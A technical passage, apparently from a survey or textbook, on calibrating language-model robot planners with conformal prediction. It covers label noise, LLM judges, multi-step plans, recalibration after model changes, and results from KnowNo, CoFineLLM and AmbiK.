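Few automatic labeling rules err only by rejecting correct outputs. Of the three rules in *Conformal Language Modeling*, the one for trivia questions comes closest. It accepts an answer only if it exactly matches a reference answer, ignoring articles, capital letters and punctuation. If the references are correct, its mistakes are mostly rejections of correct answers that are worded differently.

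The rule accepts a news summary if its word overlap (ROUGE-L) with a human summary is at least 0.35. If the same rule were applied to a robot's actions, with "put plastic bowl in microwave" as the reference, it would accept "put metal bowl in landfill bin", which throws away the wrong bowl but shares three words in the same order and scores 0.55. It would reject "microwave the plastic one", a correct rewording that scores only 0.22. Quach and colleagues chose the cut-off by checking summaries manually, and nobody has proposed it for kitchen tasks. But changing one word can also make a summary false while barely changing its score.

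The rule for chest X-rays accepts a generated report only if a program extracts the same 14 labels from it as from a radiologist's report. This is strict, since a disagreement about one minor finding is enough for rejection. But the rule ignores everything outside the 14 labels, so a report that places scarring in the wrong lung could pass, even though the side matters to a patient awaiting surgery. A bad report can also pass if the program misreads both texts in the same way.

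### How the matching threshold changes what is feasible

Many labelling rules have a numerical cut-off that designers can move. Li and colleagues accepted a sampled answer if its similarity to the reference answer met a threshold, which they set at 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. A higher threshold raised the minimum achievable risk and generally required larger prediction sets for the same error level. It also reduced the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer by more than it reduced the highest coverage its samples could reach.

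At all three matching thresholds, coverage generally met the target when the target risk was above the minimum achievable risk and missed it when the target risk was below. Each threshold defines a right answer differently, and the coverage results cannot show which definition users would agree with. Lowering the threshold can make an infeasible target feasible without improving any answers.

Designers should therefore choose the threshold before calibrating, based on human judgements of borderline matches. Azizi allows the matching rule to be tuned on a separate part of the data and then keeps it fixed. The rule combines four tests: whether one text contains the other, two measures of shared words, and a neural network's comparison of meanings. The first test alone would accept "anywhere but Amsterdam" when the reference is Amsterdam.

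### Random labelling errors

Human labellers also make mistakes, and these often make a planner more cautious. Suppose labellers mark the wrong option in 20 of 400 scenarios (5%) and ε is 0.15. The effect depends on which wrong option they mark.

| Pattern of the 20 errors | Effect on the 20 scores | True coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers mark options in which the model has almost no confidence | They move to the top | About 0.895 |
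| Labellers mark the model's confident choice when the right option has almost no confidence | They move to the bottom | About 0.80 |

In the first case, the 341st of the 400 scores is also the 341st of the 380 correct ones, so the threshold is looser than it needs to be. In the second case, 20 scores that belong at the top are at the bottom, so the threshold is too tight. Random slips resemble the first case, because most options on a list have low confidence. The second case is a real danger when labellers work quickly and can see the model's suggestions, especially if they can also see its confidences.

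Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, tested the effect of label noise using 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's label for each image, which differed from the majority vote about 5% of the time. With a target of 90%, the prediction sets grew, and their coverage of the majority's label rose to about 93%.

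Einbinder and colleagues then changed 5% of the labels in artificial data with ten classes. When the wrong labels were uniformly random, coverage was about 94%. It also stayed above the target when the errors followed a classifier's typical confusions. But when they relabelled the rarest classes as the most frequent one, coverage fell below 90%. In this last test, a score of one minus the confidence, the kind KnowNo uses, lost more coverage than one based on cumulative probabilities. They compare this relabelling to medical data, where an annotator may mistake a rare abnormal case for a normal one. The kitchen equivalent would be an unusual hazard, such as a melamine plate that labellers mistake for an ordinary one.

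The theory is similarly mixed. Einbinder and colleagues prove that KnowNo's kind of score keeps its coverage under uniformly random label errors if the model's confidences equal the true probabilities of the noisy labels. With five options, this holds even if random letters replace 64% of the labels. However, language models' confidences are rarely this accurate. Einbinder and colleagues also show that any kind of labelling error lowers coverage for at least one score. The journal version of their paper has a more cautious title, *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024).

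Designers who can bound the error rate can subtract that bound from ε before calibrating. With errors in at most 5% of scenarios and a target of 90%, they calibrate for about 95%. The formula in the 2022 version adds the error rate to ε, which would loosen the guarantee. Subtracting works for any pattern of errors, but it is stricter than necessary if the errors already make the planner cautious, and useless if the error rate exceeds ε.

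Corrections that give smaller prediction sets require more information about the label errors. *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise* (Penso and Goldberger, 2024) uses the noisy labels and the noise level to estimate the scores that clean labels would have given. On medical images, its sets were much smaller than those of competing methods and kept the required coverage. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) removes the coverage gap for thresholds updated as new data arrive, but only when errors are uniform and occur at a known rate. Neither correction suits labellers who are biased towards the model's top-ranked option.

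### Labellers who disagree

Three people may mark different bowls without any of them making a mistake. Stutz and colleagues studied this kind of disagreement using photographs of skin conditions, where finding the true diagnosis would often require an invasive test and more opinions would not settle it. Dermatologists chose among 419 conditions, and each could rank several plausible ones.

The method first turns the rankings into a probability for each label. Each expert gives a weight of 1 to a condition alone in first place and 1/2 to one alone in second, and tied conditions share the weight of their place. Suppose one labeller in the kitchen ranks the ceramic bowl first and the plastic one second, while another considers them equally good, and both exclude the metal bowl. The ceramic bowl gets 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 and the plastic one 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, whereas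 a vote would have recorded only the ceramic bowl.

With a coverage target of 73%, calibrating on only the top label covered 62% of expert opinion, weighted by these probabilities. Drawing ten labels for each calibration case closed the gap but increased the average set size from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. Stutz and colleagues warn that sets calibrated on votes can leave out a melanoma that experts had listed.

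Drawing several labels per case makes the result depend less on chance, but it weakens the guarantee that can be proved, because ten entries for one patient are not exchangeable with a single entry for a new one. The guarantee is the usual 1 − ε with one draw per case, but Stutz and colleagues prove only 1 − 2ε with more, which is 0.70 for ε = 0.15. Measured coverage still stayed close to 1 − ε, and setting aside more calibration data restores almost the full guarantee.

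In the photograph experiment by Einbinder and colleagues, sets calibrated on one person's labels covered the majority vote more often than promised, whereas here sets calibrated on the top label covered individual opinions less often than promised. Individual labels vary more than votes, and this variation enlarges the sets. Designers who have several labellers should therefore keep the individual answers. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) builds on calibration with the whole distribution of opinion. Its guarantee applies to a region of possible distributions, which a robot could not easily turn into a question about which bowl a person means.

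For safety labels, a guarantee that reflects average opinion may not be enough. If only two of five labellers know that melamine is unsuitable for microwaves, a majority vote would still accept the melamine plate. Designers could instead accept only the options that all five labellers accept. This rule is at least as strict as each labeller's own standard, so by Corollary A.1 the guarantee holds under each of those standards. However, more lists will have no acceptable option, and the rule will still miss any hazard that all five overlook.

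### Language models as judges

Judging every sampled action by hand is slow, so designers may prefer to have a language model label the acceptable ones. Like any lenient rule, a judge that is too lenient lowers true coverage. Long lists make this worse, because a set passes if the judge accepts just one of its options.

The table shows what happens if 12% of lists contain no acceptable option and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of unacceptable options, independently of each other, but makes no other errors.

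| Options per list | Chance that a list with nothing acceptable passes | Missing-option rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 19% | 9.8% |
| 20 | 64% | 4.3% |

With 20 options, a 95% target seems feasible although true coverage cannot exceed 88%. In practice, errors about similar options probably occur together, which would weaken this effect. Even so, the accuracy of single verdicts is a poor guide to the accuracy of "at least one option is acceptable".

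A judge's reliability also depends on what it is judging. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) puts conformal sets around the scores that four judges gave to summaries on a five-point scale, using human scores as the reference. All 16 combinations of judge and criterion reached the 90% coverage target. The sets contained an average of 2.82 to 4.51 of the five possible scores for coherence and relevance, but 4.47 to 4.99 for fluency and consistency. A set with nearly every score is valid but gives almost no information about the summary. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) likewise treats a wide interval as a warning not to trust the judge's score.

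A judge can withhold its verdict when it is uncertain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) calibrates an uncertainty threshold on human labels so that, with high confidence, at most a chosen share of the judge's verdicts are wrong. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains and flags the case for a person. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combines several noisy judges into one calibrated probability and can add a conformal step, which returns "correct", "incorrect" or both. With either system, a planner's designers could count undecided cases as rejections. This can only make the acceptance rule stricter, but the remaining verdicts could still include wrong acceptances.

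The human labels behind such thresholds also contain errors. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for judges that choose the better of two answers, was tested with up to 20% of the calibration labels flipped at random. The error rate of the judge's verdicts stayed below the 10% limit at every noise level, but with 20% of labels flipped, the judge abstained almost always in many of the tests. This is because even a perfect judge appears to be wrong in 20% of cases when 20% of the labels are wrong, which is above the limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that answer science questions. With 10% of labels flipped, the share of questions answered fell from 84.9% to 8.5%, and violations of the risk limit fell from 0.11 to zero.

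Both papers present this caution as a desirable way to fail, but they tested only randomly flipped labels. A labeller who tends to agree with the machine would make the machine's error rate look too low, and the threshold would then be too loose.

If designers know how often their labellers err, they can correct the judge's measured error rates. Suppose that 70% of options are acceptable. The labellers accept 95% of these and 10% of the others, while the judge accepts 90% and 20%. Measured against the labellers, the judge appears to accept 87% of acceptable options and 28% of unacceptable ones, so it looks worse than it is. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the correction. Let a be the share of all options that are acceptable and pass the judge, and b the share that are unacceptable and pass. Then

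P(judge accepts, labeller accepts) = 0.95a + 0.10b

P(judge accepts, labeller rejects) = 0.05a + 0.90b.

The designers observe the two probabilities on the left, here 0.6045 and 0.0855, and solve for a = 0.63 and b = 0.06. Dividing by the shares of acceptable and unacceptable options, 0.70 and 0.30, gives the true rates of 90% and 20%. (The labellers' overall acceptance rate reveals the 0.70 in a similar way.)

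The correction requires the judge and the labellers to err independently, given the truth about an option. This fails if, for example, both mistake melamine for ordinary plastic. A judge that made exactly the same mistakes as the labellers would match every label and so appear to make no errors.

A more direct check is to have well-informed people inspect finished prediction sets. Suppose they examine 200 sets that the judge has passed, all from new scenarios, and find six without an acceptable option. Then, with 95% confidence, fewer than 6% of all the sets the judge passes lack an acceptable option, so 90% coverage by the judge's labels means at least about 85% by the inspectors' standard.

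## Plans of several steps and changes to the model after calibration

Clearing a counter takes a robot many decisions, and one wrong decision can ruin the task. A guarantee for a single list of options is therefore too weak for a whole plan. If a planner kept the right option at each step with probability 0.85 and the steps were independent, it would keep the right option at every step of a ten-step plan only about 20% of the time. The steps are also not exchangeable, because the robot's actions change what it sees next.

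### One score for the whole plan

Ren and colleagues deal with both problems by treating a whole plan as one calibration example. A labeller works through each scenario from start to finish and marks the right option at every step, assuming that the robot has taken the right actions so far. If c₁ to c_T are the model's confidences in the right option at each of the T steps, the nonconformity score of the sequence is

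s = 1 − min { c₁, c₂, …, c_T }.

For example, a three-step plan with confidences of 0.80, 0.35 and 0.60 has a score of 0.65, which is one minus the confidence of its weakest step. The designers sort the N sequence scores and take the threshold q̂ at the usual rank.

In use, the robot cannot compute this minimum in advance because it has not yet seen the later steps. It can instead apply the same cut-off, 1 − q̂, to each step as it comes, because the lowest of several numbers is at or above the cut-off exactly when all of them are. If the sequence-level guarantee holds with probability 1 − ε, the right option is in every set with that probability.

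As long as each set has contained the right option and every answer from a helper has been correct, the robot has taken the right actions and faces a situation like those in the calibration data. If a set omits the right option, the robot may end up in unfamiliar situations, but that task counts as a failure in the proof. The steps within a scenario can therefore depend on one another in any way, provided that whole scenarios are exchangeable.

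The method needs more labelling, which took Ren and colleagues about four hours for 400 scenarios of several steps, compared with an hour and a half for single-step ones. The method also lowers the cut-off. To cover 85% of ten-step plans with independent steps, a planner has to cover 98.4% of individual steps. A cruder method, which divides the error level of 0.15 by ten and is valid under any dependence between steps, would require 98.5%, so the gain over it is tiny. The gain is larger when difficult steps cluster in the same scenarios. If all the misses fell in the same 15% of scenarios, 85% coverage per step would be enough.

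### How missing options add up

If the list at any step contains no acceptable option and there is no catch-all, no threshold can make the prediction set include an acceptable sequence. If steps are independent and the missing-option rate is m per step, coverage for a plan of T steps is at most (1 − m)^T.

| Missing-option rate per step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
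| 2% | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 12% | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

A 2% rate of bad lists would hardly matter for a single decision, but it makes an 85% target impossible over ten steps. About 73 of 400 ten-step calibration sequences would contain at least one bad list, so the threshold would be infinite and the planner would keep every option at every step. To reach 85% over ten steps, the rate per step must be at most 1.6%, even if the threshold never removes a right option.

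Independence is an assumption, and Lin and colleagues give the exact relation for two steps. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their outcomes have correlation ρ, then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.98, this gives 0.960 for independent steps and 0.970 for a correlation of 0.5. Over ten steps with m = 0.02, the ceiling could be as low as 0.80, if no plan has more than one bad list, or as high as 0.98, if the bad lists all occur in the same 2% of plans. Independent steps give 0.82, which is close to the worst case.

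Real failures seem to cluster. Lin and colleagues measured success at individual steps in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. For both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed if all the earlier steps had. Multiplying the steps' separate success rates therefore underestimated the success rate of runs longer than a few steps. These measurements cover all kinds of errors, so missing options alone may cluster more or less.

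A catch-all option also removes this ceiling, provided the plan continues after the person names the missing action. When Wang and colleagues tested generated options for their robot teams, plans often stopped at "other option, not listed" and remained incomplete.

Even when the plan continues, the model's weakness at recognising bad lists is a bigger problem in long sequences. With m = 0.02 and a single decision, the catch-all is the right label in about 8 of 400 calibration scenarios, too few to force the cut-off down at an 85% target. With ten steps, about 73 of the 400 sequences include the catch-all as a label at least once, and the model's confidence in it may become the minimum for the whole sequence. If that confidence is almost zero, the cut-off also falls almost to zero, and the robot asks for help even at the easy steps.

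### Several acceptable plans

Many tasks have more than one right plan. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a robot can pick up three blocks in any order. For a single step, they calibrate on the acceptable option with the highest confidence. In a longer plan, the acceptable options at each step depend on the earlier choices, since a robot that has already picked up the blue block should not try to pick it up again.

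In their Proposition 4, Ren and colleagues treat the valid plans as branches of a tree and keep only one branch. At each step, they select the highest-scored option that is acceptable given the earlier actions. The remaining branch has one label per step, so they can calibrate on it as before, but the resulting guarantee covers only that branch.

When several options remain, the person must therefore choose the acceptable one that the model ranks highest. Ren and colleagues show the options in order of confidence and ask the person to follow this rule. Only the person can leave the branch, because any acceptable option the robot acts on alone is the one with the highest confidence.

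To see what can go wrong, suppose a user asks a robot to put an apple in the compost bin and an empty can in the recycling bin, in either order. The cut-off is 0.21.

| First action | Confidence | Right second action | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple in compost | 0.45 | Can in recycling | 0.80 |
| Can in recycling | 0.40 | Apple in compost | 0.15 |

The calibrated branch starts with the apple. The lowest confidence in that branch is 0.45, so the prediction sets cover it. Both first actions pass the cut-off, and the robot asks which to do. If the person chooses the can, the right second action fails the cut-off. Suppose that, after the can is recycled, the model gives 0.70 to recycling the apple as well and little to anything else. The robot then puts the apple in the recycling bin without asking, even though the person's answer was sensible and the prediction sets covered the calibrated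 branch.

If people always choose acceptable options but sometimes ignore the ranking, then

P(task fails) ≤ ε + P(the person leaves the branch).

With ε = 0.15 and departures in 10% of tasks, the limit on failures rises to 25%. Single-step plans do not have this problem, because any acceptable choice completes the task.

Designers could let the person tick every acceptable option in the set and have the software carry out the highest-ranked one. They could instead calibrate on the whole tree. For every situation the robot can reach through acceptable choices, they would find the highest confidence the model gives to an acceptable option, and then use the lowest of these values. In the example the values are 0.45, 0.80 and 0.15, so the score rises from 0.55 to 0.85. The person could then choose any acceptable option without weakening the guarantee. However, the sets would be larger and the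 labelling slower, since three blocks in any order lead to ten situations instead of three.

The single branch is not always the easiest for the model. If the two second-step confidences in the table were swapped, the rule would still start with the apple, and the lowest confidence on the branch would be 0.15. Starting with the can would raise it to 0.40, but nobody could know this at the first step without looking ahead.

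### Several plans for several robots

Wang and colleagues use the same rule in S-ATLAS. They calibrate on the plan formed by the highest-scored feasible decision at each step. The user must pick the highest-scored feasible action from the set, so the robot has to show the user its scores. Each sequence includes the decisions of every robot, so a plan for three robots over ten time steps has 30 confidences, and the lowest determines its score. Because the list of actions is fixed, a feasible mission never lacks the options it needs, but confidences can still be low.

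In KnowNo, the robot can observe the result of one action before planning the next. S-ATLAS completes the plan before any robot moves, so the text at each step contains earlier decisions but not their results. Wang and colleagues suggest executing each action as soon as the robots have chosen it and updating the description from their sensors, but leave the formal treatment of changing environments to future work.

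S-ATLAS can also try a different order of robots before it asks a person for help. In one mission, a bottle of water was inside a closed fridge. The first robot's set contained both going to the bottle and going to the fridge. When another robot chose first, its set contained only going to the fridge, so S-ATLAS did not need to ask. Changing the order avoided a question in two of five scenarios that Wang and colleagues examined.

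Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee survives because the order of robots may also vary in the calibration data. But the software keeps a new order because it produces sets with one option, and that option may be wrong even when the model is confident in it. A guarantee for randomly drawn orders does not automatically hold for orders selected this way. With two complete attempts at a plan, the general limit on the probability of failure would be 2ε. Wang and colleagues switched reordering off when they measured how often missions succeeded.

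### When an agent's own history changes the data

Lin and colleagues list conformal guarantees for whole trajectories among ten open problems. Calibrating each step separately gives no guarantee for the whole trajectory. An agent's actions also affect what it observes later, so the agent causes part of the distribution shift. Lin and colleagues suggest that time-series methods, which adjust the error level as observations arrive, could be a starting point, but they consider agents harder because of this feedback.

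Sequence-level calibration solves part of the problem because it allows dependence within a scenario. Its guarantee covers agents that stay on the labelled path, but not what happens after they leave it. In the proof, a first mistake is a failure even if the robot recovers and completes the task, for example by taking a can back out of the wrong bin.

For the long tasks that Lin and colleagues tested, ignoring recovery makes little difference. In ALFWorld, the agents undid the damage from their first error in about six out of ten affected episodes, but completed the task in fewer than one in ten because they had used up too much of their 50-step limit. An agent with more time, or with a person nearby to correct it, could do much better than the guarantee.

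### When the old threshold expires

A threshold is specific to the system that produced the calibration scores. If the designers replace the language model, edit the prompt, change the sampling temperature or add examples to a memory that the model consults, future scores may come from a different distribution. The lists of options may also change, and so may the letter of the correct option.

A more accurate model can have lower coverage under the threshold calibrated for the model it replaced. Suppose the old model ranks the right option first in 70% of scenarios but spreads its confidence across several options, so the right option passes the threshold of 0.21 in 85% of scenarios. The new model ranks the right option first in 80% of scenarios and gives nearly all its confidence to its first choice. Under the old threshold, coverage falls to 80%, and the robot rarely asks for help because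 usually only one option passes.

Changing the temperature can have the same effect if the designers apply it to the option scores. Halving it squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. If the five confidences are 0.60, 0.25, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the second-ranked option drops to about 0.15 and no longer passes the cut-off. The robot then acts without asking, although the options and their order are the same.

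How much work recalibration takes depends on what has changed.

| Change | What the designers have to redo |
|---|---|
| A different error level | Take a different rank from the existing scores |
| A new model, prompt or temperature for scoring only | Score the stored lists again and recompute the threshold |
| A new model, prompt, temperature or memory for writing options | Generate new lists, label and score them, and recompute the threshold |

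When a task has several acceptable plans, even a change in scoring can require new labels, because the new confidences may select a branch of the tree whose later steps nobody has labelled. A memory that grows during use is even harder to handle, because each new entry can change the next list of options. Designers can freeze the memory while the robot is in service and recalibrate whenever they update it.

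### Recalibration during training

The planner in *CoFineLLM* changes throughout training, so the method recalibrates it repeatedly. A robot moves through a simulated grid with keys, balls, boxes and doors, and receives missions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". At each step, a small language model, Gemma3-1B, chooses among six fixed actions, such as turning left or picking something up. Because the list is fixed, the calibration labels remain usable when the model's weights change.

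Ordinary training raises the model's confidence in the right action. CoFineLLM adds a penalty for prediction sets that contain the right action along with a wrong one. If the right action and the strongest wrong one both pass the cut-off, the penalty is the amount by which the wrong one exceeds it. With a cut-off of 0.21 and a confidence of 0.40 in the strongest wrong action, the penalty is 0.19. If the right action does not pass, there is no penalty, so the model first learns which action is right. (The software uses a smooth approximation of this rule.)

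The penalty depends on the threshold, which depends on the weights. The software therefore rescores 400 calibration missions after every K rounds of training, where the designers choose K, and recomputes the threshold from the lowest confidence in each mission. Training uses 4,000 other missions. Between updates, the threshold is slightly out of date, which can make training less efficient but doesn't affect users. Before deployment, the designers need a new threshold for the final weights. A strict guarantee also requires fresh calibration missions, because the first 400 influenced the weights through the penalty.

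Before training, the model often gave high confidence to wrong actions, and at a 95% target the planner kept all six actions at every step. The table compares ordinary training with CoFineLLM on 400 test missions, averaged over three runs. The researchers trained with a 95% target and recomputed the threshold for the other targets.

| Target | Steps with a request for help, ordinary training | Steps with a request for help, with the penalty | Missions without any request, ordinary training | Missions without any request, with the penalty |
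|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

The penalty helped at every target, though only slightly at 96%. Requests for help add up over a plan, just as missing options do. At the 95% target, the robot asked for help in fewer than one step in ten, but in about half of all missions.

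With either kind of training, the planner produced a correct plan in 96% to 99% of missions, even when the target was 85%. Split conformal prediction normally gives coverage much closer to its target. One possible reason is that the test may count any correct plan as a success, whereas calibration uses a single labelled plan.

The researchers also tested the trained planner on 80 missions with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars in a smaller grid, keeping the threshold from the original environment. It produced correct plans in 98.1% of missions, although exchangeability no longer held. The smaller grid may have made the missions easier. An old threshold can also fall far short of its target coverage. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) kept the questions the same but changed the surrounding context, and coverage fell to 74% under a threshold set for 90%.

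## What experiments with planners measured

A threshold's guarantee holds only for scenarios like the ones used to calibrate it, so the results of a planner experiment depend on where its scenarios came from. For each KnowNo experiment, Ren and colleagues defined a distribution of environments, instructions and goals. They drew 400 calibration scenarios at random from this distribution and took the test scenarios from it too.

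### KnowNo's designed scenarios

The simulated tabletop has three blocks and three bowls, and the instructions are vague in one of three ways: attribute (calling a bowl a "receptacle"), numeric ("a few blocks") or spatial ("next to"). Ren and colleagues ran 200 trials of each kind with a target success rate of 85%, and KnowNo stayed closer to the target overall than the methods without calibration. In a related test at the same error level, KnowNo asked for help in 18% of attribute scenarios, 79% of numeric ones and 69% of spatial ones. A good planner can work out what "receptacle" refers to, but the numeric instructions don't specify whether "a few" means two or three. As with the two drawers, a planner has to ask in at least 70% of such cases to reach 85%, so a better model could have avoided few of the numeric questions.

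In the second experiment, a real robot arm sorted three toy food items onto two plates according to the invented person's preferences. All three items were among the ten that the prompt covered in only about 4% of scenarios, so the robot nearly always had to guess or ask. The third experiment used the kitchen robot and the seven types of instruction described earlier.

| Experiment and method | Target | Plan success | Task success | Trials with a request for help |
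|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Sorting, Simple Set | none guaranteed | 0.76 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Sorting, no help | none | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | none guaranteed | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0 |

Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's plan success, so the two methods differ mainly in how often they ask.

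Plan success means that the robot chose the right actions, with the person's help where it asked. Task success also requires the arm to carry them out. In 50 sorting trials with KnowNo, the arm failed once, so plan success was 0.76 and task success 0.74. In the kitchen, plan success was 0.87 and task success 0.76. The controller's 86% success rate explains this larger gap, since 0.87 × 0.86 is about 0.75. The calibration covers only the plan, so the 85% target in the kitchen did not apply to finished tasks, and task success was 9 percentage points below it.

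Help raised plan success in the kitchen from 0.62 to 0.87. If the trials with and without help are comparable, about 25 of every 67 questions corrected a wrong choice. The rest either confirmed the model's first choice or did not make the plan succeed. An instruction-tuned version of the language model produced smaller sets, averaging 1.86 options instead of 2.22, but led to questions just as often.

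### How often the catch-all was the right answer

Ren and colleagues do not report how often "an option not listed here" was the correct label, so readers cannot tell how much of the 0.87 plan success came from scenarios where the person had to supply an action because the model had listed no acceptable one. Without help, the model's first choice was right in 62% of kitchen scenarios. If choosing "an option not listed here" counted as a failure, at least 62% of the lists contained an acceptable action, and the missing-option rate could have been anywhere from zero to about 38%.

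In the other two experiments, the model's list of four options is unlikely to omit every right one because the tasks allow so few possibilities. With three food items and two plates, there are six possible first moves, and three are right, so any four different moves include a right one. Only four moves remain at the second step and two at the third, so a list of four can hold them all. In the spatial instructions, "next to" has four possible meanings, which four options can also cover. Requests in a real home allow more sensible actions than this.

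### AmbiK's crowded kitchens

*AmbiK*, published at the ACL conference in 2025, is a harder test. It contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks in text form, each with a clear instruction and an ambiguous version that differs by a few words. The scenes list an average of 22.8 objects, compared with three on KnowNo's counter, and the plans average 7.4 actions. Language models wrote the tasks, and three people checked and corrected them.

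The researchers classify ambiguity by what a robot needs to know to resolve it.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share of pairs | Example | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 42% | Pour coffee into "a mug" when there is a ceramic one and a glass one | Always ask |
| Common-sense knowledge | 42.5% | Crack "two eggs" into the blender when there are chicken and goose eggs | Usually act |
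| Safety | 15.5% | "Heat up some water" for tea when there is a kettle and a microwave | Usually act, though an obvious question is more excusable |

The reasoning comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who described how cooperative speakers leave out what listeners already know. For example, people expect a cook to wash salad vegetables, so someone who wants them unwashed has to say so.

The researchers tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods. LAP multiplies each option's score by estimates of whether the action is possible, based on whether the objects are in the scene and how strongly the model agrees that the action is feasible and safe. LofreeCP, which Su and colleagues developed for models that reveal only their text output, scores options by how often they recur in repeated samples, how similar they are to one another in meaning, and how varied the samples are. Each method had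 100 calibration examples and a target of 80%.

For every task, the dataset lists keywords that the intended action should contain, such as "glass". The main measure is the percentage of these keywords found in the prediction set.

| Method and model | Clear tasks | Preferences | Common sense | Safety | Help rate (range over the four categories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 28 | 6 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
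| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| KnowNo, Llama-2-7B | 32 | 32 | 32 | 26 | 54–58 |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 36 | 17 | 16 | 18 | 50–52 |
| LAP, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LAP, GPT-4 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| LAP, Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LAP, Llama-3-8B | 29 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 8–9 |
| LofreeCP, GPT-3.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 | 13 | 24–40 |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 18–27 |
| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 53 | 47 | 46 | 53 | 99–100 |
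| LofreeCP, Llama-3-8B | 44 | 29 | 25 | 30 | 75–81 |

No method asked at the right times. LofreeCP with GPT-3.5 asked in 34% of the clear tasks but only 24% of the preference tasks, where it should always have asked. LofreeCP with Llama-2-7B had the best keyword figures, but it asked almost every time.

### Why the AmbiK results are so low

The researchers conclude that a model's token probabilities are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. That may be true, but poor scores alone cannot explain these results. With any score, a target of 80% and 100 calibration examples should give coverage between about 72% and 88%. A poor score makes the sets large. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* describes this effect in vision-language models, whose overconfidence in ambiguous scenes leads to oversized sets and too many questions. On AmbiK, KnowNo with GPT-3.5 instead produced no set with more than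 one option, and its sets contained only about 20% of the keywords, averaged over equal numbers of clear and ambiguous tasks.

The labels explain part of the shortfall. For preference tasks, any object that fits the wording of the request counts as correct in calibration, but only the one the user intended counts in the test. If the user asks for "the food storage container" to be filled with honey, for example, the plastic and glass containers are both correct in calibration, but only the glass one is correct in the test. The guarantee therefore covers options that fit the request, which may not include the one the user intended. This mismatch affects only about a fifth of all tasks. For the others, the calibration labels match the test keywords, and the results are still far below 80%.

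Missing options probably contribute too. The printed prompt for choosing an option has only the letters A to D, with no catch-all. In one of the worked examples that teach the model to write options, the kitchen has four kinds of cheese, but the list includes only three of them and a yogurt, so a user who wanted the mozzarella sticks would have no right option. *AmbiK* does not report how often the right option was missing or how the calibration treated those lists.

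Still, omissions are unlikely to account for most of the gap. If the researchers dropped such lists from the calibration, coverage would be 0.80 × (1 − m), where m is the share of lists with omissions. For coverage to fall to 0.28, the figure for KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on clear tasks, m would have to be 65%. But a simpler method called Binary, in which the same model writes one action and marks it "certain" or "uncertain", included 69% of the keywords on those tasks. Four options from that model should rarely include fewer of the keywords than one action does.

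Some of the problem seems to come from the calibration or the measurements. Binary and a method that never asks for help use the same prompt to write their single action, but the second has a keyword score of zero for every model. For LAP with GPT-3.5 on clear tasks, the paper gives 2% in one place and 41% in another. The researchers also repeated KnowNo's kitchen experiment on its original 300 tasks. KnowNo succeeded in 79% of cases, close to the 80% target, but LAP succeeded in 17% and LofreeCP in 14%. LAP reweights the same kind of options that KnowNo scores, so with a correctly fitted threshold it would also have come near 80%, though it would have asked more questions if its scores were worse.

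The help rates are also hard to interpret because *AmbiK* counts a request for help only if the set has more than one option, whereas KnowNo also asks when the set is empty. A planner with a recorded help rate of zero might have asked for help in many of these scenarios under KnowNo's rule. The dataset is still useful for testing planners in realistic scenes, but these figures are weak evidence of how well a correctly calibrated planner would do.

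### Tests with newer models

Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, provide better evidence that KnowNo's confidences are a weak guide to success. They reran KnowNo's kitchen and tabletop tasks with Llama 3 models and checked how well the confidence in the best option predicted success. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if higher confidence always went with higher success, was 0.34 in the kitchen and 0.30 on the tabletop. Asking the model whether the instruction was ambiguous gave 0.43 in the kitchen. A trained estimator that combines ambiguity, familiarity and expected success reached 0.47 in the kitchen and 0.64 on the tabletop, but it needs labelled examples from those tasks. Yin and colleagues did not measure coverage. Under a conformal threshold, scores that predict success better would mean fewer questions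 for the same success rate.

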